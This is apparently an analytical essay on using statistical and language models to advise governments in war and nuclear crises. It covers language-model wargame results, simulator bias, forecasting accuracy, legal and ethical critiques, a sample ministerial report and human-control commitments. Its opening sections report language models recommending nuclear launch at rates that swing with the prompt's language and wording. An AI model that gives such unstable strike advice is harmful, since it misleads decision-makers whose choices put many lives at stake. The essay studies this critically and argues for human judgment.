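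This is probably the best evidence so far that what people have written about nuclear weapons affects a model's advice, but it is indirect because Touchent couldn't inspect the training text. A change in wording also raised the launch rate as much as a change of language did. Switching to French raised Gemini Pro 3.1's rate from 53 to 100 percent when Alpha was winning, and adding an instruction to reason in English to a question already in English raised Claude Sonnet's rate from 40 to 93 percent.

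The results are more informative about learned policies than about Japanese. The record of past crises is the same in every language, so a policy that depended only on that record and the facts of the case would give the same advice in every language. If the advice changes with the language, it also depends on something else. The gap between 93 and 17 percent also sets a minimum for the error. Whatever the right launch rate is when the two sides are level, at least one of those answers is wrong by 38 percentage points or more.

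People are inconsistent too. Framing affects their judgments, experts disagree, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models' answers. This is a fair defense of using a model as one adviser among several, but it doesn't support the claim that the model has learned its policy from history.

Consistent answers wouldn't be enough either, because they can still be wrong, and without real outcomes nobody can tell whether they are. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs in every language and position. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. Developers have since released stronger models, which may also be more consistent.

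### More games, same simulator

Running the simulator more often doesn't solve this problem. Suppose players in a simulation use nuclear weapons in 20 percent of games, while real leaders in the same crisis would do so 2 percent of the time. After n games, the expected squared error of the estimate is

0.2 × 0.8 / n + (0.20 − 0.02)²

The first term is chance variation, which shrinks as more games are played. The second is the simulator's bias, which doesn't depend on the number of games. The two are equal after about five games, so most of the benefit of repetition comes from those first few. After 100 games, the 95 percent interval runs from 12 to 28 percent. After 10,000, it runs from 19.2 to 20.8 percent, so the additional games make the estimate much more precise but don't bring it closer to 2 percent.

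One can also express a simulator's accuracy as an equivalent number of real crises. If the true risk of war is 5 percent and the simulator's estimate would still be off by b after unlimited games, that estimate is about as accurate as one from 0.05 × 0.95 / b² independent real crises.

| Simulator's bias | Equivalent number of real crises |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 475 |
| 2 points | 119 |
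| 5 points | 19 |
| 10 points | 5 |

A simulator that was off by one percentage point would be almost as informative as the entire ICB list. But confirming that accuracy would require knowing the real risk to within a percentage point, which would take about 1,800 real crises. Checking a simulator's estimates of nuclear use is even harder, because there is no real case to compare them with.

Mixing simulated crises with real ones hides the problem. If a modeler adds 10,000 simulated crises, 20 percent of which end in war, to 512 real ones with a 5 percent rate, the combined rate is 19 percent, so the real crises have almost no influence on the result. Adjusting the simulator until it reproduces the historical rate doesn't solve this, because two simulators can match the same record and still give different estimates of what would have happened otherwise, as King and Zeng's two models of United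 Nations operations did.

A better argument for synthetic data is that a bias may cancel out in comparisons. If players are too aggressive by the same amount after a blockade and after a strike, the difference between the two will still be right. The cyber experiment relies on this. Its finding about overconfidence could hold even if its 9 percent rate of nuclear use is far too high for real cabinets.

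There is already evidence that the bias in language models doesn't stay constant. In Touchent's English runs, Claude Sonnet's launch rate fell by only 4 points when Alpha moved from a losing to a level position, and by 53 when Alpha moved from level to winning. In Japanese, the same changes lowered the rate by 73 and 17 points. An analyst working in English would conclude that leaders stop short of a strike once they are winning, while one working in Japanese would conclude that they do so as soon as they are no longer losing.

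Some uses of simulation don't require the frequencies to be right. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI, describes a method in which the researcher supplies a language model with doctrine, historical cases and findings from human exercises, then works through detailed scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. The stated aim is exploration rather than prediction. Panda and Reddie would keep people as the players and use language models to write scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond and sort through hundreds of pages of notes afterward. If a player does something nobody had considered, one game is enough to add that move to the list of possibilities. For example, a single game in the summer of 1962 in which the Soviet player shipped missiles to Cuba would have been useful, though Kennedy could not have learned from even a thousand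 such games how likely that move was.

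## Deciding what a learned model may be used for

A model can be worth using even if it predicts crises poorly. It only has to do better than the leaders and advisers a government would otherwise rely on, who learn from the same history and usually from much less of it.

### Three analogies for Vietnam

In 1964 and 1965, Lyndon Johnson's administration had to decide whether to bomb North Vietnam and send troops to the South. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to study these decisions, and concluded that three historical analogies can account for them. Officials took Korea as evidence that American force could stop a Communist invasion, but also that too much of it might bring China into the war, so they escalated gradually. They took Munich as evidence that giving way would lead to a bigger war later. Dien Bien Phu, where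 Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954, was a reason not to intervene at all, but it influenced officials less.

Khong argues that officials use analogies to work out what kind of situation they face and which options might succeed, and not just, as skeptics think, to sell decisions they have already made. Drawing on psychology, he explains that officials often do this badly because people pick cases that look similar on the surface and then ignore evidence that doesn't fit. Even a single precedent can support opposite policies. NYSEAN's teaching case *Americanizing The Vietnam War* includes an exercise in which the reader has to explain to Johnson why there were so many contradictory "lessons of Korea."

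If a president reasons from three past cases, giving Korea 80 percent of the weight and the other two 10 percent each, the effective sample size is 1/(0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or only about 1.5 cases. Even a badly flawed list of 512 crises can add useful evidence.

Experts' forecasts have a poor record too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on more than 80,000 forecasts by 284 experts. On average the experts were about as accurate as someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple rules that projected recent trends forward. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one.

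Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements about international affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50 percent to everything, which scores 0.250. They also tended to believe whatever the question proposed. For example, one group judged the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and another judged the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two groups' answers should have added up to 100 percent, but across 280 such pairs of questions, the average total was 110.

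These were quick answers to a survey, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were underconfident. But leaders in a crisis often have to rely on quick judgments.

The comparison with human advisers justifies giving them statistics but not adopting a learned policy, because a model that forecasts better than a cabinet may still be no better at judging whether a blockade is better than a strike. A government can also get much of the benefit without a model. Some of Friedman's officials first spent two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been, and they had an average score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Friedman advises people who think something is likely to consider a figure closer to 60 percent than to 90. For the statements that officials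 had rated at 90 percent, answering 60 would have cut the average squared error from 0.35 to 0.25. So the fair comparison for a learned model is an adviser with some training and a table of base rates.

### What lawyers, economists and ethicists expect

The legal scholars Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, thought it inevitable that governments would use algorithms to help decide when to use force. They thought this might help a state that fears an attack compare the harm it would suffer by waiting with the harm it would cause by striking needlessly. Health officials routinely weigh false alarms against missed cases in this way, but the three scholars doubted that leaders considering war are as careful.

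However, they doubted that there is enough data. Few incidents since 1945 are internationally recognized as armed attacks, and their circumstances differ so much that comparing them may be pointless. A state may also mass troops without planning to use them, as Iraq did near Kuwait in the 1990s. They suggested that states might have to wait for enough data before building such tools. Collecting enough data on conventional attacks could take a very long time.

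Deeks and colleagues add that a bare statement that an attack is 90 percent likely gives leaders too little information, because they can't see where the number comes from. They may also misunderstand what it measures. Because attacks are rare, a system that catches 90 percent of them can still raise mostly false alarms. An official who mistakes that 90 percent for the chance that an alarm is correct could start a war over a false one.

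More data would not settle what a government wants. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, separate prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which sets the value of each outcome. They argue that judgment becomes more valuable as machines make prediction easier, because decisions need both. They expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and people to have the advantage where data are sparse and goals are disputed, as in strategy and command.

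That advantage is comparative. People may be the better choice for strategy and still be bad at it, as Friedman's results suggest.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect adversaries to adapt. If a model learns that mobilization usually precedes war and so recommends concessions when a rival mobilizes, a rival who finds out has a reason to mobilize as a bluff. Mobilization then stops predicting war, and the model's past accuracy no longer indicates how accurate it will be in the future.

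The defense analyst Paul Scharre makes a stronger claim in Breaking Defense (2025). He expects an AI system would fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis, because there have been no nuclear wars to learn from and AI systems can't adapt to situations outside their training data. This worry is fair for a model fitted only to coded crises but too sweeping for current language models, which can reason about situations that data doesn't cover.

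Holmes and Wheeler argued in 2024 that AI has a role even in nuclear crises, but that it should complement human judgment, not replace it. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they think its unemotional perspective could help leaders work out an adversary's motives, though it cannot feel fear or trust. This would be useful in a spiral, where each side mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. The language models that gave pacifists and sociopaths nearly the same moves are a reason for caution, but a suggested motive can help even if the model can't estimate how likely it is, because an adviser can check it against intelligence.

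Peters (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. He wants the US military to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

### Does a number do harm?

*AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) raises an objection that would apply even to a fairly accurate model. Renic starts from two principles in the just war tradition: a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success, or carry out a limited strike that is likely to escalate. Both seem to call for a probability, so leaders will be tempted to get one from a machine. Renic fears that they will then trust that estimate too much and stop thinking about what it leaves out, such as morale, luck and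 what would count as success.

His best example is NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011. A model would surely have predicted a quick military victory and been right, but the country then collapsed into disorder. Officials asked whether the intervention would succeed militarily, but they also needed to ask what would happen afterward.

Both sides of this argument cite Vietnam. Khong uses it to show leaders reasoning badly from analogies. Renic uses it to show the danger of trusting numbers, since American officials relied on irrelevant and often inaccurate statistics and dismissed Vietnamese history. Renic also concedes that people have a dismal record. Russian and Western experts, working without a learned policy, widely but wrongly expected Ukraine to collapse quickly in 2022.

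Friedman's *War and Chance* (2019) argues that foreign policy officials often avoid assessing uncertainty and that this makes important decisions worse. A president who orders a limited strike accepts some risk of escalation whether or not anyone has put a number on it, and advisers can argue about a number more easily than about the word "unlikely." Renic is right that a single precise figure creates false confidence, but leaving out the number would only hide the guess. It is better to give a range and the cases it is based on.

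Keeping a person in charge of the final decision helps less than it seems to. Deeks and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even against one's own experience. This bias could be worse in a crisis, because an official who wrongly overrules a warning may leave the country open to attack. Renic cites a report that Israeli personnel often spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by an AI system called Lavender before approving a bombing. The person approving the bombing could hardly have checked the evidence in that time.

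*Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces thirteen articles on AI and the decision to go to war, several of which propose changes to institutions. Renic would keep slow stages in the decision process so that people have time to deliberate. Heng wants governments to train decision-makers and question groupthink. Sienknecht proposes an oversight body whose members would accept responsibility for decisions informed by AI. Logan looks for ways to hold officials accountable when the usual record of meetings and memoranda no longer explains a decision.

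Erskine and Miller also point out that the 18 organizations in the American intelligence community may each use their own systems and send the president competing assessments. That would be confusing, but agreement could be more dangerous if several agencies used the same underlying model, because the president might mistake a shared error for independent confirmation.

### Five uses and the evidence for each

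These arguments apply less strongly to a list of similar crises, which a historian can check in an afternoon, than to a recommendation to strike, which nobody can check until it is too late. Participants at a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) were likewise less worried about outputs that people can check without time pressure.

| Use | Evidence it needs | Sign that the evidence is lacking |
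|---|---|---|
| Retrieving comparable cases | Historians who don't know which cases the model chose pick many of the same ones | The list changes when someone rewords the request |
| Stating base rates | A clear definition of the outcome, and cases that begin before the fighting does | The rate changes greatly with the dataset or the start date |
| Warning | Forecasts of later crises that beat the average rate | Too many false alarms for the staff to investigate, or a Brier score no better than the average rate would get |
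| Ranking options | Enough similar crises in which leaders took each option, with a record of why they did | The order reverses when the analyst drops one crisis or changes one variable |
| Choosing | Everything that ranking needs, plus losses set by accountable officials | The choice changes within the range of losses that those officials find reasonable |

The record can support the first two uses now, provided someone corrects the coding errors. Using a model for warning is defensible when deciding which rivalries to watch. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* goes further, quoting a report that calls it irresponsible to ignore modern forecasting methods, though the same report also calls for continuous evaluation. Ranking fails for most options that matter in a nuclear crisis, because leaders have rarely or never taken them. Choosing would therefore fail too, and it also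 depends on values that no dataset contains.

### A sample report to a minister

Suppose a country's neighbor has moved two divisions to a disputed stretch of border and demanded that the country withdraw its police within ten days. Nobody has fired a shot, and the neighbor has a nuclear-armed ally. The country's foreign minister wants to know how dangerous this is and whether to protest, mobilize or strike the divisions preemptively.

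An analyst must first choose which past crises to count. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, objects to starting from all pairs of countries, since almost none are close to fighting, and uses the International Crisis Behavior data instead. About 42 percent of crises since 1945 reached serious clashes or full-scale war. The rate was about 37 percent when leaders saw lower stakes and 69 percent when they thought their country's existence was in danger. It was about 19 percent for crises triggered by a non-violent military move, such as a mobilization, and 61 percent for those triggered by violence, although in some of those the war had already started.

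The minister's crisis belongs to the 42 percent group, the 37 percent group and the 19 percent group. None of these rates is the right one, because what matters is how often crises with this trigger and these stakes became violent, and that rate could even lie outside the range of the other three. The analyst has to go back to the cases and count. With invented counts, the report might read:

> Since 1945, 30 crises between neighbors have begun with a non-violent military move over territory. Six of them (20 percent) reached serious clashes or full-scale war. Allowing for rivals that appear more than once, the underlying risk could be anywhere from 5 to 45 percent. Only one of the six became a full-scale war, too few for a separate estimate. The annex describes the five closest cases and how each differs from this one. Seventeen of the 30 governments protested or asked for talks, and two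 of those crises reached serious clashes or war. Eleven mobilized, and three of those crises escalated that far. This does not show that protesting is safer, because chance alone would often produce such a difference, and some governments may have mobilized because they already expected an attack. Two governments struck first, but neither faced an adversary with a nuclear-armed ally, so we give no estimate for a strike. We also give none for joint border patrols, which no government in these cases tried. These figures do not include this week's intelligence, and they no longer apply if anyone opens fire, if the ally puts its nuclear forces on alert or if the demand changes.

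The range is wide because there are only 30 crises and some involve the same rivals. If the crises fall into groups of three, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they carry about as much information as 19 independent cases.

Even so, a range of 5 to 45 percent can settle some decisions. If preparing hospitals costs 1 unit and being caught unprepared costs 50, preparing is worthwhile at any risk above 2 percent, so the minister should do it. Evacuating the border towns might be worthwhile only above 30 percent. The report can't settle that, so the minister will have to rely on intelligence about what the neighbor intends.

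The analyst should set the rules for withholding an answer before the crisis, when nobody yet has a favorite option. For example, the analyst might require at least ten effective cases for any estimate, withhold an estimate when every precedent lacks a feature that could change the outcome, such as the nuclear-armed ally, or withhold a ranking that reverses when one crisis is left out. The minimum of ten is arbitrary, but it is better to set an arbitrary minimum in advance than to choose one later to let a favored option through.

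An adviser may complain when the report gives no estimate for the option the minister most wants to know about, but the omission is useful because anyone who favors a strike then has to defend it with evidence about this neighbor and this ally, and can't cite the model as support. Under the same rules, Kennedy's advisers would have had no estimate in October 1962 for an air strike on the missiles in Cuba, and would have had to argue about it much as they did.

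When the minister reads the report also matters. Friedman notes that first impressions anchor later judgments, so the advisers should write down their own estimates before they see the model's. CNAS, a research institute in Washington, found in a case study of American drug policy in Colombia that forecasts had the most impact when they departed from the internal consensus and came with a framework for making the decision (CNAS, 2017). If every adviser had written 70 percent, the model's range of 5 to 45 percent would give them a difference to explain.

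### Official commitments on human control

Governments have made promises about only part of this. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Defense Department repeated the pledge in 2024. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to maintain human control of nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

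Erskine and Miller, who collected these statements in January 2026, found very little inclination anywhere to automate such decisions fully. They also cite a nonbinding "Blueprint for Action" that 61 states supported at a summit in Seoul in September 2024. It calls human control and involvement especially crucial for nuclear decisions.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending such an agreement to all nuclear-armed states or, failing that, asking leaders to declare individually that they don't intend to use AI in launch decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) sets out five principles for using AI with nuclear weapons, including meaningful human control of the decision process.

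Decisions to start a conventional war have received much less attention. Erskine and Miller call this a blind spot, because international talks have concentrated on weapons and targeting. But in December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons, and the secretary-general published a report on the replies in June 2025.

Most of the nuclear commitments concern who makes the decision. The American pledge and the Seoul document also cover the information used to make it, but they require only that people take part. A government could keep all these commitments and still use a model to rank a blockade against a strike, as long as people were involved in the analysis and a person gave the order.
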